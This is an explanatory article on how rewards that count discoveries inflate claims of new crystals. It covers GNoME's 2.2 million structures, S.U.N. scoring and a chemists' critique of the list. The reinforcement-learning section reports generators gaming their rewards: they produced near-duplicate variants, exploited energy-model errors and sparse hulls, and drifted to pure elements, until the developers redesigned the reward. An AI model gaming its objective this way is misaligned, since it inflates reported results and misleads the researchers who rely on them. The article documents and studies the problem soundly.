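# Rewarding the number of discoveries: how AI systems come to claim too many new materials, compounds and hypotheses

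## Crystals, computed stability and what "new" can mean

Materials discovery is the search for solids that nobody has made or described before. Much of it now takes place on computers. One program proposes a crystal, another estimates whether it would hold together, and those that pass go onto a list. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million new crystal structures from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, when the main experimental record held about 200,000 entries. The robotic A-Lab and Microsoft's generative model MatterGen have produced claims of the same kind. How many discoveries such a list contains depends on what counts as one structure, how reliable the stability calculations are, and in which sense an entry is new.

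Here, an "entry" is one unchecked item on a list of claimed discoveries. A "count reward" is any training objective, search criterion or professional credit that increases with the number of discoveries claimed.

A reward that rises with the number of claimed discoveries and never falls for false or redundant ones favours claiming more, whether it acts on a model in training or on a research group, and even if nobody is dishonest. If each entry earns one unit of credit when it is announced, an entry with a 1% chance of being a real discovery earns as much as one with a 90% chance, and both are worth adding. If only entries that survive a later check earn credit, the doubtful entry is still worth 0.01 units on average, so a longer list still earns more as long as adding entries takes almost no effort.

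### What a crystal structure is

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern in three dimensions. Sodium chloride, or table salt, has one of the simplest patterns. Its unit cell, the box that repeats, is usually drawn as a cube about 5.6 ångströms (0.56 nanometres) wide. Sodium atoms occupy the corners and the centres of the faces, and chlorine atoms occupy the middle of each edge and the centre of the cube. These positions are called sites. Neighbouring cubes share the atoms on their boundaries, so each cube contains the equivalent of four sodium and four chlorine atoms.

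The pattern is also symmetric, meaning that certain rotations, reflections and shifts leave it looking the same. Crystallographers sort the possible combinations of these operations into 230 space groups, and salt belongs to number 225.

A structure type, or prototype, is the arrangement of sites in a crystal, regardless of which elements occupy them. Magnesium oxide, lead sulfide and titanium carbide all have the rock-salt structure type, as do most compounds of an alkali metal with a halogen. Caesium chloride has a different one, in which each caesium atom sits in the middle of a cube of eight chlorines. Structure types make it easy to propose crystals, since a program can put other elements on the sites of a known arrangement.

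One crystal can also be described in many ways. Salt can be described by the cube, by its smallest possible cell (a slanted one with one sodium and one chlorine atom), or by a block of eight cubes. Counting structures therefore requires a matching criterion, a rule for deciding when two descriptions are of the same crystal. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (Negishi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual one, a routine named StructureMatcher. It first compares the compositions and stops if they differ. Otherwise, it reduces both structures to their smallest cells, tries every way of laying one over the other, and declares a match if the worst-fitting pair of atoms lies within a set tolerance.

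Salt is a compound, a definite chemical substance. Some chemists call a compound a "material" only if it has shown some use, and part of the later dispute depends on this distinction.

### From an energy to a verdict of "stable"

The standard tool for judging an unmade crystal is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical approximation. The exact equations for all the electrons in a solid are too hard to solve, so DFT works with the electron density, which is the amount of electron charge at each point. It uses an approximate formula, called the functional, for the part of the energy that nobody can calculate exactly. The user supplies the elements and the starting positions of the atoms. The program calculates the total energy, moves the atoms a little, and repeats until the energy stops falling. The results normally describe the crystal at absolute zero.

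A total energy means little until one compares it with something. The first comparison is with the pure elements, and it gives the formation energy, here per atom:

$$\Delta E_f(\mathrm{NaCl}) = \frac{E(\mathrm{NaCl}) - \mu_{\mathrm{Na}} - \mu_{\mathrm{Cl}}}{2}$$

where the two μ terms are the energies per atom of pure sodium and pure chlorine. A negative value means that the elements release energy when they combine. It does not mean that the compound is stable, because the atoms might do better still in some other combination of compounds.

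A small example shows how to settle this with the convex hull. At ordinary pressure sodium and chlorine form only one compound, NaCl, so the three formulas in the table are hypothetical. Every energy here is an invented round number in electronvolts (eV) per atom. NaCl has a formation energy of −2.0, and the pure elements have zero by definition. The convex hull is the V formed by straight lines from sodium down to NaCl and back up to chlorine on a plot of energy against the share of chlorine atoms. It marks the lowest energy that any mixture of the known substances can reach at each composition.

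| Candidate | Share of chlorine | Formation energy | Against the first hull | Against the hull with all candidates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na₃Cl | 1/4 | −0.70 | 0.30 above | 0.30 above |
| NaCl₂ | 2/3 | −1.50 | 0.17 below | on the hull |
| NaCl₃ | 3/4 | −1.05 | 0.05 below | 0.075 above |

Na₃Cl can lower its energy by 0.30 eV per atom by decomposing into sodium metal and salt, but a careless compiler might list it because its formation energy is negative. At a chlorine share of one quarter, the hull lies at −1.0 eV per atom, which is the energy of the metal and salt together. Such cases are common. In *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, Bartel counts 46,582 compounds, out of 85,014 from one large database, that have a negative formation energy but lie above the hull.

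NaCl₃ lies 0.05 eV below the first hull, so it looks like a discovery. But adding NaCl₂ to the calculation lowers the hull, which leaves NaCl₃ above it. For the same reason, of GNoME's 2.2 million structures that lay below an earlier hull, only 381,000 remained on the hull once all of them were included in calculating it.

A hull's accuracy depends on how complete its list of competing substances is. Adding a substance can lower the hull but never raise it, so a compound from a little-explored chemical system may look more stable than it is. The risk grows with the number of elements. Bartel reports that for 91% of four-element compounds, the decomposition products include at least one compound of three or more elements, so comparing four-element compounds only with two-element ones would make most of them look too stable.

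The energies also have errors. Bartel gives average errors against measured values of 0.034 eV per atom where a compound decomposes only into other compounds, and 0.073 to 0.090 eV, depending on the functional, where a pure element takes part. NaCl₃ would decompose into salt and chlorine, a pure element, so its winning margin of 0.05 eV was smaller than the typical error. Temperature can also change the ranking, and chemists have made many thousands of compounds that DFT calculations at absolute zero place above the hull. Many groups therefore accept anything within a tolerance, often 0.1 eV per atom, which would put NaCl₃ back on the list.

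### Ordered and disordered crystals

Salt is an ordered crystal because each site holds one particular element. If half of the chlorine is replaced with bromine, a similar but larger atom, the two elements can share the chlorine sites at random. Each of those sites is then equally likely to hold either element, though the arrangement of sites is still that of rock salt. Such a crystal is disordered, and experimenters record its shared sites as partly occupied by each element.

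DFT needs a definite element on every site. Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project*, explain that a disordered compound must therefore be replaced by an ordered stand-in before it can be computed, and that more than one stand-in is possible. For a mixed salt of sodium chloride and sodium bromide, a program might put chlorine and bromine in alternate layers. The resulting crystal would have lower symmetry and the formula Na₂ClBr, and a search for that exact structure could find nothing although chemists know the mixed salt well. Thermodynamics determines whether the layers would survive at the temperature used to make the crystal. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, treat order and disorder as the ends of a continuum, with many real solids in between, and warn that AI searches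 which ignore disorder may misjudge novelty.

### What the databases hold

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is the main record of crystal structures found by experiment. Merchant and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 of its roughly 200,000 entries in 2023 were stable. The Materials Project, which opened in 2011, holds computed structures and properties for 178,627 materials, according to Horton and colleagues. It took many of its structures from ICSD and other experimental collections and calculated their energies, so an entry may describe a substance that chemists have made or one that exists only as a calculation. Alexandria is also a computed database, and a large share of its compounds are hypothetical. Computed collections fill a gap because, according to Berkeley Lab (2026), experimental data exist for fewer than one percent of the compounds in the open literature.

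The choice of database also affects whether a material counts as stable, because the hull is calculated from the database. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, the MatterGen paper, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) ran DFT on 1,024 generated structures. About 13% of them fell below the Materials Project's hull, but only 3% fell below a hull built from all three databases. With the tolerance of 0.1 eV, the figures were 78% and 75%, so a generous threshold hides most of the difference between using a smaller and a larger set of competing materials.

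### Four senses of "new"

A structure is new to the model if it doesn't match anything in the model's training data. *CrystalReasoner* (2026) measures novelty this way, against the 24,231 structures used to fine-tune its model. This is a fair test of whether a model copies, but a weak test of discovery. MatterGen, for example, generated more than 2,000 structures that were absent from its training data but that experimenters had already recorded in ICSD.

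"New to a database" is a stricter sense of "new" if the database is large. Whether a structure qualifies depends on the reference set, meaning the known structures it is compared with, and on the date. In the published MatterGen paper, the reference set has 850,384 ordered structures and 117,652 disordered ones, and 61% of the generated structures are new to it. The preprint, *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023), reported about 68% against 1,081,850 structures. The matching rule also changed between the two versions, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the reference set. Databases also grow, partly by adding the disputed lists themselves. The Materials Project's *Database Versions* page shows about 117,000 GNoME entries after the June 2026 release. If a generator proposes one of those crystals today, it will count as known when compared with that database, even if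 nobody has made it.

A compound is new to science if nobody has made or described it anywhere. No database search can prove this. Horton and colleagues mention that text-mining of the literature has turned up compositions missing from ICSD, so finding no match there is only evidence of novelty.

An entry may also be new as a structure type. If sodium bromide were discovered today, it would be a new compound but not a new structure type, because its atoms are arranged like those in table salt. Merchant and colleagues report both numbers for GNoME, whose 381,000 structures on the updated hull correspond to some 45,500 new prototypes. The usual matching rule cannot distinguish the two kinds of novelty. Negishi and colleagues compare the usual form of zinc oxide with two other crystals: zinc oxide in the rock-salt arrangement, and gallium nitride, which has the usual zinc oxide arrangement but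 different elements. StructureMatcher returns "different" for both pairs. Their graded measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives composition most of the weight, puts the first pair 0.11 apart and the second 0.70. These distances depend on the weights, which someone has to choose.

### The S.U.N. rate

Developers of crystal generators commonly report the stable, unique and novel (S.U.N.) rate: the share of generated crystals that are computed to be stable, do not repeat each other and are absent from the reference set. For *n* generated structures,

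$$\text{S.U.N. rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i)\,U(x_i)\,N(x_i)$$

Each factor is 1 or 0, and a structure counts only if all three are 1. S is 1 if the structure's energy above the hull is at or below the chosen threshold, U is 1 if the structure matches no earlier one in the batch, and N is 1 if it matches nothing in the reference set.

Each part of the S.U.N. rate (stable, unique, novel) depends on a setting. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (2026) lists the energy estimator, the relaxation procedure, the structure matcher and the novelty database, and recommends reporting the three separate rates beside the combined one. Changing the stability threshold alone can affect the combined rate more than changing the model does. *DynaCrys* (2026) reports that the generator DiffCSP++ has a S.U.N. rate of 7.71% with the threshold at zero and 37.95%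 with the threshold at 0.1 eV per atom. Checking stability with a standard DFT program lowered the second figure to 24.47%. Novelty is the easiest of the three to obtain. *SymADiT* (2026) points out that moving the atoms of a known structure far enough can stop it from matching anything, whether or not the result is physically realistic. The stability test then has to exclude the unrealistic structures.

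Repeated structures lower the rate, because it divides by the number of structures generated, but they don't lower a total. MatterGen's share of unique structures falls from 100% in a batch of 1,000 to 52% in a batch of 10 million, yet the larger batch still contains at least 5.2 million distinct structures. A developer who gains credit from the total therefore has an incentive to keep generating. The score can also be used directly in training. Negishi and colleagues used S.U.N. scores, in both all-or-nothing and graded forms, as the reward in reinforcement learning for a crystal generator, so the matcher's tolerance and the contents of the reference set affect what the model learns to produce.

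## How the count of 2.2 million crystals was produced and what was rewarded

A count of discoveries can serve as a reward at three points. Training can change a model's parameters in whatever way raises the count. During the search, people can use the count to choose settings and decide what to try next. Once a team announces a total, it can receive public credit for it. For GNoME, the count played no part in training, some part in the search, and a very large part in the announcement.

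### Proposing candidates

Merchant and colleagues started from 2021 copies of two computed collections, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database, and generated candidates from them in two ways.

The structural pipeline generated candidates by replacing elements in known crystals. An existing statistical model estimates how readily one ion can replace another, but it was fitted to known compounds and gives low probabilities to unusual swaps. The team changed the model's settings to produce more candidates and favour unfamiliar ones. They also let the program replace an element on only some of its sites. From a crystal with the formula A₂B₂O₆, for example, it could reach A₂BB′O₆, which a full replacement would miss. Early experiments kept only those partial replacements whose electric charges balanced, but the team later dropped this rule to get even more candidates. The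 pipeline proposed over a billion structures. Of the 381,000 crystals on the final hull, 232,477 trace back to a partial replacement.

A substitution was allowed only if neither database already contained the resulting composition. Merchant and colleagues preferred this test to a structure matcher, which can miss similar structures. The test is strict in that it excludes new arrangements of known formulas, but it allows any unlisted formula, including Na₂ClBr, an ordered version of a mixed salt that chemists already know.

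The compositional pipeline started from a formula alone. Chemists usually require the typical charges of the elements in a formula to add up to zero. This rule excludes some real compounds, such as Li₁₅Si₄, so the team loosened it. If a network predicted that a formula lay within 0.05 eV per atom of stability, another program generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms to test with DFT.

### Filtering, checking and retraining

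GNoME's networks predict energies. The structural version represents a crystal as a graph, with a node for each atom and a link between atoms less than 4 ångströms apart. The network updates each node's numbers several times using those of its neighbours, and the last layer turns the result into an energy. The first network was trained on about 69,000 Materials Project entries and had an average error of 0.021 eV per atom.

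Ten such networks evaluated each structural candidate. A substituted crystal usually has the wrong size at first, because the new atoms are larger or smaller than the old ones. The networks therefore estimated its energy at 20 volumes, between 80% and 120% of the starting value, and the team used the lowest estimate. The team kept candidates within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull, because a cutoff at the hull itself would have excluded some crystals that turn out to be stable once their atoms relax. For each composition, the team ran DFT only on the structure with the lowest predicted energy.

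DFT then relaxed the structure and calculated its energy, which determined whether the structure counted as stable. All the results became training data for the next round of networks. The stable crystals also became starting points for new substitutions, so each one could lead to several new candidates. The team ran this cycle six times.

The hit rate is the share of structures predicted to be stable that DFT confirms. Merchant and colleagues describe a steady rise over the six rounds:

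| | Structural pipeline | Compositional pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at the start | under 6% | under 3% |
| Hit rate at the end | over 80% | 33% |
| What counts as one attempt | one structure | one formula, tried in 100 arrangements |

"Scaling deep learning for materials discovery" puts the hit rate of earlier work at about 1%. The average error of its own structural networks fell to 0.011 eV per atom.

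A crystal counts as a hit if it is stable compared with those in the Materials Project, even if it is unstable compared with GNoME's other finds, so the invented NaCl₃ from the earlier example would be a hit. The hit rate also doesn't measure how different a crystal is from those already known. Park and Walsh (2025), in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, note that chemists expect compounds similar to known ones to be stable more often than dissimilar ones. A search could therefore raise its hit rate by staying close to what it has already found. This is unlikely to fully explain GNoME's hit rate, because its networks' performance also improved on randomly generated structures, which are unlike the substituted crystals they had learned from.

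### How the published figures relate

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2.2 million | GNoME structures below the hull of earlier databases |
| 381,000 | GNoME structures on the hull after all of them have joined it |
| 421,000 | All crystals on that updated hull, from GNoME and from earlier work |
| 48,000 | Stable crystals from earlier work, as of July 2023 |
| 20,000 | Stable crystals among the experimental records in ICSD |
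| 736 | GNoME structures that match an experimental record in ICSD |
| 184 | Matches to crystals that experimenters found after the project began |

Only about 17% of the 2.2 million remain on the updated hull, because the new structures also compete with one another. The hull has 421,000 crystals in total, so about 40,000 of them are earlier ones, down from 48,000 because the new structures displaced some. Merchant and colleagues put the number displaced at 5,000 or more, and they expect later discoveries to displace some of GNoME's crystals too.

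The computed energies held up fairly well when the team repeated calculations with a more accurate functional, so the choice of functional is a weak reason to doubt the list. In the repeated calculations, 84% of the two- and three-element crystals stayed stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element crystals they tested. The comparable figure for the Materials Project is 90%.

In January 2023 the team searched ICSD and found 4,235 records with the same formula as a GNoME structure. They could read the structures of 4,180, and 736 of these matched GNoME's. They regard this as a lower bound, since they required the formulas to agree exactly. But only 184 of the matches were new discoveries made since the start of the project. The other 552 must have been in the experimental literature already, though missing from the databases that GNoME used. These 552 are good evidence that the method can pick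 out crystals that exist, but not that GNoME found them first.

### Where the number found brought a reward

The networks were trained for accuracy, so predicting that more crystals were stable could not improve a network's score. If a network wrongly predicted that a crystal was stable, the DFT result showed the error and the next round of training corrected it.

Merchant and colleagues judged the search pipeline by its hit rate and the number of stable materials it found. They changed the substitution model to propose more candidates, which was scientifically reasonable, since a search confined to familiar combinations will find little. But the only bad candidates these two measures discourage are unstable ones, which waste a DFT calculation and lower the hit rate. A stable crystal that differs trivially from a previous one raises both measures. The composition test and the limit of one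 structure per formula removed some of this redundancy, but they let through families of crystals with the same arrangement of atoms and slightly different elements.

Public credit depended much more directly on the count. Merchant and colleagues claim in their abstract "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The increase from 48,000 to 421,000 is a factor of 8.8, which they describe as "almost" an order of magnitude in the body of the paper and "more than" one in the conclusion. The factor is 12 if one starts from the 35,000 stable crystals known in 2021. The phrase "known to humanity" is a more serious problem, because the total combines crystals that someone has made with crystals that exist only as calculations.

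In DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) called the 2.2 million crystals "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They did not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct from their statement that computational methods had found 28,000 new materials over the previous decade. At that rate of 2,800 a year, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years.

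The two numbers in that division measure different things. The 28,000, which is the difference between the 48,000 and the 20,000 in the table, counts crystals that were still stable when compared with everything else known at the time. The matching figure for GNoME is 381,000, which gives 136 years at the same past rate. The pace had also been rising. Between 2021 and 2023 the total outside GNoME grew by 13,000, and at that rate 381,000 crystals would take about 60 years, although part of the growth may reflect an extra database in the later count. The comparison therefore changes by a factor of more than ten depending on which count is announced and which past rate is used.

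Public accounts also overstated the 736 matches. Merchant and Cubuk wrote that outside researchers had created all 736 "in concurrent work", which fits the 184 recent ones but not the 552 older ones. The next day, Silicon Republic's *DeepMind discovers millions of potential materials using AI* (2023) reported that DeepMind claimed researchers had already used its model to create 736 new materials, although the matches came from a check against independent work. The Independent repeated both the 2.2 million and 800-year figures.

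The larger number is still cited. In September 2025 the start-up Periodic Labs, which Cubuk co-founded after leaving DeepMind, announced a first funding round of $300 million. When introducing Cubuk, Bort (2025), in *Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers raise whopping $300M seed to automate science*, described GNoME as a tool that "discovered over 2 million new crystals". The larger number had become part of a researcher's reputation, but this does not show that investors paid for the count, and the other founder was a former vice-president of research at OpenAI.

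Cubuk has since described the list more modestly, saying in a 2025 Nature news feature that GNoME's main purpose is to point towards promising compounds that need further investigation. Jonathan Godwin, who left DeepMind in 2022 to found a materials company, told the same magazine that it was "pretty implausible" to call 2.2 million unsynthesised things new materials. Other chemists objected to the list's contents as well as its size.

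### Generators trained on a reward for novelty

Some newer systems build the count into training. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates crystals, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring crystals more likely. The score doesn't have to include novelty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two generators, MatInvent and RLFEF, that are rewarded for crystals with low formation energy.

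Developers add novelty to the reward because rewarding stability alone tends to produce known crystals. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) took 47,795 structures from a generator that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and kept the 2,500 that scored best on stability. Among these, only 11.5% of the valid structures were absent from a reference set of about 5.3 million.

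A reward for novelty does not always require a material to be new to science. *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (2026), a training environment for crystal search, weights stability at 0.80, light and abundant elements at 0.10, and novelty at 0.10. It counts a formula as novel if it has not yet come up in the current run, so table salt would earn the novelty reward the first time the program proposed it.

Park and Walsh used a stricter test for their generator, Chemeleon2. Its "creativity" reward gives the full reward only to a structure that matches nothing in the training data or the rest of the batch. When they combined this only with a reward for stability, the generator came to produce nearly identical compositions with slightly different cell dimensions and atomic positions, and each variant counted as unique and novel. They prevented this by adding a reward for diversity, which measures how much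 each structure helps the batch cover the range of known crystals.

With all the terms in place, the S.U.N. rate at a tolerance of 0.1 eV per atom rose from 15.9% to 61.3%. Many of the resulting crystals still had familiar structures. Park and Walsh say the model found favourable structure types and then mixed more elements into them, as in NdGdClI, which has a structure like rock salt. They acknowledge that similar elements in such crystals might share sites at random.

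Prakash and colleagues adapted this reward for their own generator:

$$r = r_{\text{pen}} + c_{\text{occ}}\,(r_{\text{stab}} + r_{\text{creat}} - r_{\text{pen}}) + 0.4\,r_{\text{mmd}}$$

The floor, $r_{\text{pen}}$, is −1. The stability term, $r_{\text{stab}}$, is zero for a crystal on or below the hull and falls by 1 for each eV per atom above it, down to a minimum of −1. The creativity term, $r_{\text{creat}}$, is 1 for a structure that is both unique and novel, 0 for one that is neither, and in between for the rest. The factor $c_{\text{occ}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the reward towards the floor when a composition recurs within a group of generated structures. The last term is a bonus for bringing the batch's distribution of compositions closer to that of the training data.

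The following values come from the formula, without the diversity bonus and with $c_{\text{occ}}$ equal to 1:

| Generated structure | Stability term | Creativity term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and novel, on the hull | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unique and novel, 0.1 eV per atom above the hull | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Unique and novel, 1 eV per atom above the hull | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither unique nor novel, on the hull | 0 | 0 | 0 |

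Full creativity therefore adds as much reward as 1 eV per atom of stability, ten times the tolerance that many groups allow. A new structure with no realistic chance of existing gets the same reward as a repeat of a known stable one. Training compares each structure with others from the same starting point, so it still favors new crystals near the hull where the model can find them. "Novel" here means only new to the model, whose training set comes from the Materials Project.

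Prakash and colleagues arrived at this version after the generator had exploited several earlier ones. When they rewarded a low formation energy, the share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%. These crystals were strongly bound, but their median energy was 1.08 eV per atom above the hull. When they rewarded distance below the hull without a limit, the generator moved to compounds of lithium and oxygen for which the energy model gave falsely low energies. They then capped the reward at the hull, and the generator moved to chemical systems with few known competitors, where almost anything looks stable.

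They next gave neither credit nor penalty to any structure whose chemical system had fewer than 12 known competitors near the hull. Because structures in those systems could not be penalised, the generator moved towards them and began to produce pure elements in unfamiliar packings. Magnesium in a face-centred cubic arrangement, for example, counts as stable, unique and novel because its energy is close to that of ordinary magnesium and no reference structure matches it. On a standard test of 2,500 structures, the number that passed rose from 336 before reinforcement learning to 939 after it, but 502 of the 939 were single elements, and the number of compounds rose only from 329 to 437. The reward caused this shift, not the training data. Another version of the generator, first trained on the Alexandria database, had no single-element structures among its successes in 1,000 attempts before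 reinforcement learning and 104 afterwards.

Giving every single-element structure the floor reward removed the incentive to do this. The final model produced 1,138 structures that passed the test, of which 1,134 were compounds. The team used DFT to check 22 of its stability claims where the hull had enough competitors, and the calculations agreed with 20. Nearly a quarter of the 1,138 lay on hulls with too few competitors to show whether they were stable, and Prakash and colleagues treat those as candidates, not discoveries.

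## Inspecting a sample by hand: the critique by Cheetham and Seshadri

In April 2024, just over four months after GNoME's announcement, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) published *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, a critique based on reading part of GNoME's list. Both are chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with decades of experience discovering inorganic compounds by experiment. They looked for known compounds that resembled the entries and asked what was still new about each entry.

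Press reports described only part of what Cheetham and Seshadri examined. 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* mentioned a random sample of the 380,000 stable structures but omitted its size, which was ten. Silicon Republic (2024) mentioned only the first 250 entries of a smaller collection, the GNoME Explorer, which is part of the Materials Project.

| What they examined | How they chose it | What they report |
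|---|---|---|
| 250 of the 2,047 entries in the GNoME Explorer | The first 250 in the listing | Examples of several faults |
| 10 of the 384,870 entries in GNoME's stable list | At random | A known structural counterpart for all ten |
| All 384,870 entries in the stable list | No selection | Counts of space groups and of radioactive elements |

The 250 entries cannot be used to estimate an error rate because they came first in the listing, Cheetham and Seshadri were looking for obvious faults in them, and the paper doesn't give the number of entries with each fault. Only the ten random entries can be used to estimate what share of the whole list has a known counterpart.

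### Credible, novel and useful

Cheetham and Seshadri propose three tests for a predicted compound. It should be credible, meaning an experimenter could realistically make it with the proposed structure. It should be novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of known compounds. There should also be some evidence that it is useful.

TbSmF₃₀ fails the test of credibility. Terbium and samarium usually form ions with a charge of +3, so one of each can balance six fluoride ions, but this entry has 30 fluorine atoms. Many of them form F₂ molecules inside the crystal, a feature that Cheetham and Seshadri say is absent from the literature on fluorides. They suggest that such entries may arise because it is hard to calculate the energy of fluorine gas, and that energy affects whether a fluorine-rich crystal looks stable. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that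 most high-school students could see that a simpler GNoME prediction, H₂O₁₁, was wrong.

Nobody had demonstrated a function for any of the 384,870 entries, so none passes the test of usefulness. By Cheetham and Seshadri's definition, they are proposed compounds and not yet materials. GNoME's paper lists possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri doubt these would work. Many of them contain ions such as telluride or iodide, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages. Oxides and fluorides withstand the voltages better but usually hold lithium too tightly to conduct it well.

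This test does little to separate good entries from bad ones, because every entry in a list of purely computed crystals would fail it. It is more relevant to the announcement's promise of "millions of new materials".

The test of novelty is the hardest to apply, because the paper doesn't define a "trivial" extension. Its abstract describes new compositions in known structure types as new compounds and calls their discovery an important goal of chemistry. By that description, K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, an entry that the critics consider unsurprising, would qualify as a new compound. It closely resembles the known phosphate K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, with arsenic in place of phosphorus and a unit cell 3% to 4% longer in each direction. Chemists know that arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, so they could have guessed this compound without a computer, which makes the prediction less impressive but doesn't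 make it wrong.

### How an entry reduces to a known structure

Some entries look new partly because of how the database writes their formulas. One appears as Ac(ErB₈)₃, which suggests that each erbium atom is grouped with eight borons, but the crystal contains no such group. Cheetham and Seshadri rewrite the formula as AcEr₃(B₆)₄, which makes the compound recognisable as a hexaboride, a compound of a metal with clusters of six boron atoms.

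The best-known example is lanthanum hexaboride, LaB₆. Its unit cell is a cube about 4.1 ångströms wide, with one metal atom and one boron cluster. The cell in the GNoME entry has the same width but is 16.5 ångströms tall, almost exactly the height of four stacked cubes. One cube contains actinium and the other three contain erbium. If the two metals shared their sites at random, a single LaB₆-type cube would be enough to describe the crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri leave open whether actinium and erbium would stay in separate layers.

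One of the ten random entries, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, takes more steps:

1. Hafnium and zirconium are so similar chemically that they would almost certainly share sites. In a compound with this much metal, niobium would probably share those sites as well.
2. Writing M for any of the three metals gives 4 + 1 + 11 = 16 atoms of M, so the formula becomes M₁₆Ir₈N₄. Dividing by four gives M₄Ir₂N.
3. A search of ICSD for zirconium, iridium and nitrogen finds Zr₄Ir₂N, which has the same proportions.
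4. The unit cells look different, because the known compound has a cubic cell and the entry has a slanted one with a quarter of the volume. But the slanted cell has angles of 59.7°. At exactly 60°, and with sides of equal length, it would be the smallest cell of a face-centred cubic crystal, and the cube is four times as large. Table salt can be described in the same two ways.

The entry is therefore new only if hafnium, zirconium and niobium occupy separate sites. A program that compares formulas would miss the resemblance, because no known compound has this exact combination of elements.

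Tb₁₆Ho(ErIr₄)₃ reduces in the same way. It has 20 rare-earth atoms for every 12 of iridium, a ratio of 5 to 3, and Tb₅Ir₃ is a known compound. Its unit cell measures 10.905 by 6.299 ångströms, and the entry's measures 10.92 by 6.38. Cheetham and Seshadri think such similar rare earths are highly unlikely to separate in a real crystal, although DFT will separate them because it leaves out the entropy that favours mixing.

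The arsenate's match doesn't depend on mixing any atoms. Neither does that of Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, the only one of the ten random entries with the same space group as its known counterpart. Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ belongs to a common family of alloys called sigma phases, and the critics found it "indeed impressive" that the method could identify new compositions there. These two entries should be judged differently from the rare-earth alloy. If the rare earths mix, the ordered crystal on the list does not exist. The arsenate could be exactly as GNoME predicts, though few chemists would find it surprising.

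### Symmetry across the whole list

Putting similar atoms on separate sites usually lowers a crystal's symmetry, so a list with many such entries should contain an unusually large share of low-symmetry crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri tested this by counting how many of the 384,870 entries fall in each space group and comparing the results with published statistics for the ICSD. The comparison depends partly on whether a crystal has a centre of symmetry, a point with every atom matched by an identical one at the same distance on the opposite side.

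| | GNoME's stable list | ICSD |
|---|---|---|
| Two commonest space groups | Pm and P1, 23% together | Pnma and P2₁/c, about 16% together |
| Share in Pnma | 1.56% | about 8% |
| Share in P2₁/c | 0.7% | about 8% |
| Commonest group without a centre of symmetry | Pm, 12.7% | about 1% |

The four most common space groups in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they cover just over a third of the entries. In ICSD, only one of the 24 most common space groups lacks one. More than 39,000 GNoME entries are in P1, whose only symmetry is the repetition of the unit cell.

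This comparison covers the whole list, and anyone can repeat it without judging individual entries. It is good evidence that the list differs systematically from the crystals that experimenters find, but it doesn't identify the wrong entries or show how many there are, because real crystals can also have low symmetry. Part of the difference comes from the search method, since about 60% of GNoME's stable crystals trace back to a partial replacement. This doesn't show whether the atoms would stay on those sites. The critics also considered whether the entries might be real low-temperature forms, since many compounds become less symmetric as they cool, but they saw no evidence of this in the ones they examined.

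### Radioactive elements

Cheetham and Seshadri found that 18,138 entries, or 4.7% of the list, contain promethium, actinium or protactinium. These elements are radioactive and available only in tiny quantities. About 6,754 of the entries contain actinium. A ton of uranium from ore yields less than a milligram of actinium, and they know of no industrial use for its ionic compounds. The few such compounds that chemists have made have the same structures as the corresponding lanthanum compounds.

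A search can therefore easily increase its total by using actinium. A program can take a stable lanthanum compound, replace the lanthanum with actinium, and get another crystal that is likely to be stable in the calculation. The prediction may well be correct, but hardly anyone could make the compound or would have a reason to.

Another 23,529 entries, or 6.1%, contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together the two groups make up 41,667 entries, almost 11% of the list. Cheetham and Seshadri call for removing only the first group, of 18,138. The case for removing the second is weaker, because nuclear reactors produce technetium and plutonium in quantity, and plutonium compounds matter for nuclear fuel and waste.

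### What ten matches out of ten support

Suppose that a share *p* of the list has a known structural counterpart. The chance that ten random entries all have one is *p* to the power of ten. The 95% lower limit is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p^{10} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74$$

With 95% confidence, then, at least about 74% of the list has a known structural counterpart, which is some 285,000 entries. (A two-sided interval, which many statisticians would use by default, has a lower end of 69%.) The result assumes that the draw was truly random and that all ten matches are correct. The sample cannot show that nearly every entry has a counterpart, because ten matches would be unsurprising for a wide range of true shares:

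| True share with a known counterpart | Chance that ten out of ten match |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 88% | 28% |
| 74% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Cheetham and Seshadri conclude that the list contains few new structure types, whereas Merchant and colleagues had counted about 45,500. If each new type had only one entry, about 12% of the list would have no known counterpart, and a sample of ten would contain none of these entries 28% of the time. The sample is therefore consistent with GNoME's figure, but would be hard to reconcile with it if the new types averaged more than about two entries each. The two sides may also define a new type differently. A program that sorts crystals by symmetry can classify an ordered version of a known disordered crystal as a new type, whereas the critics would trace it back to the known one.

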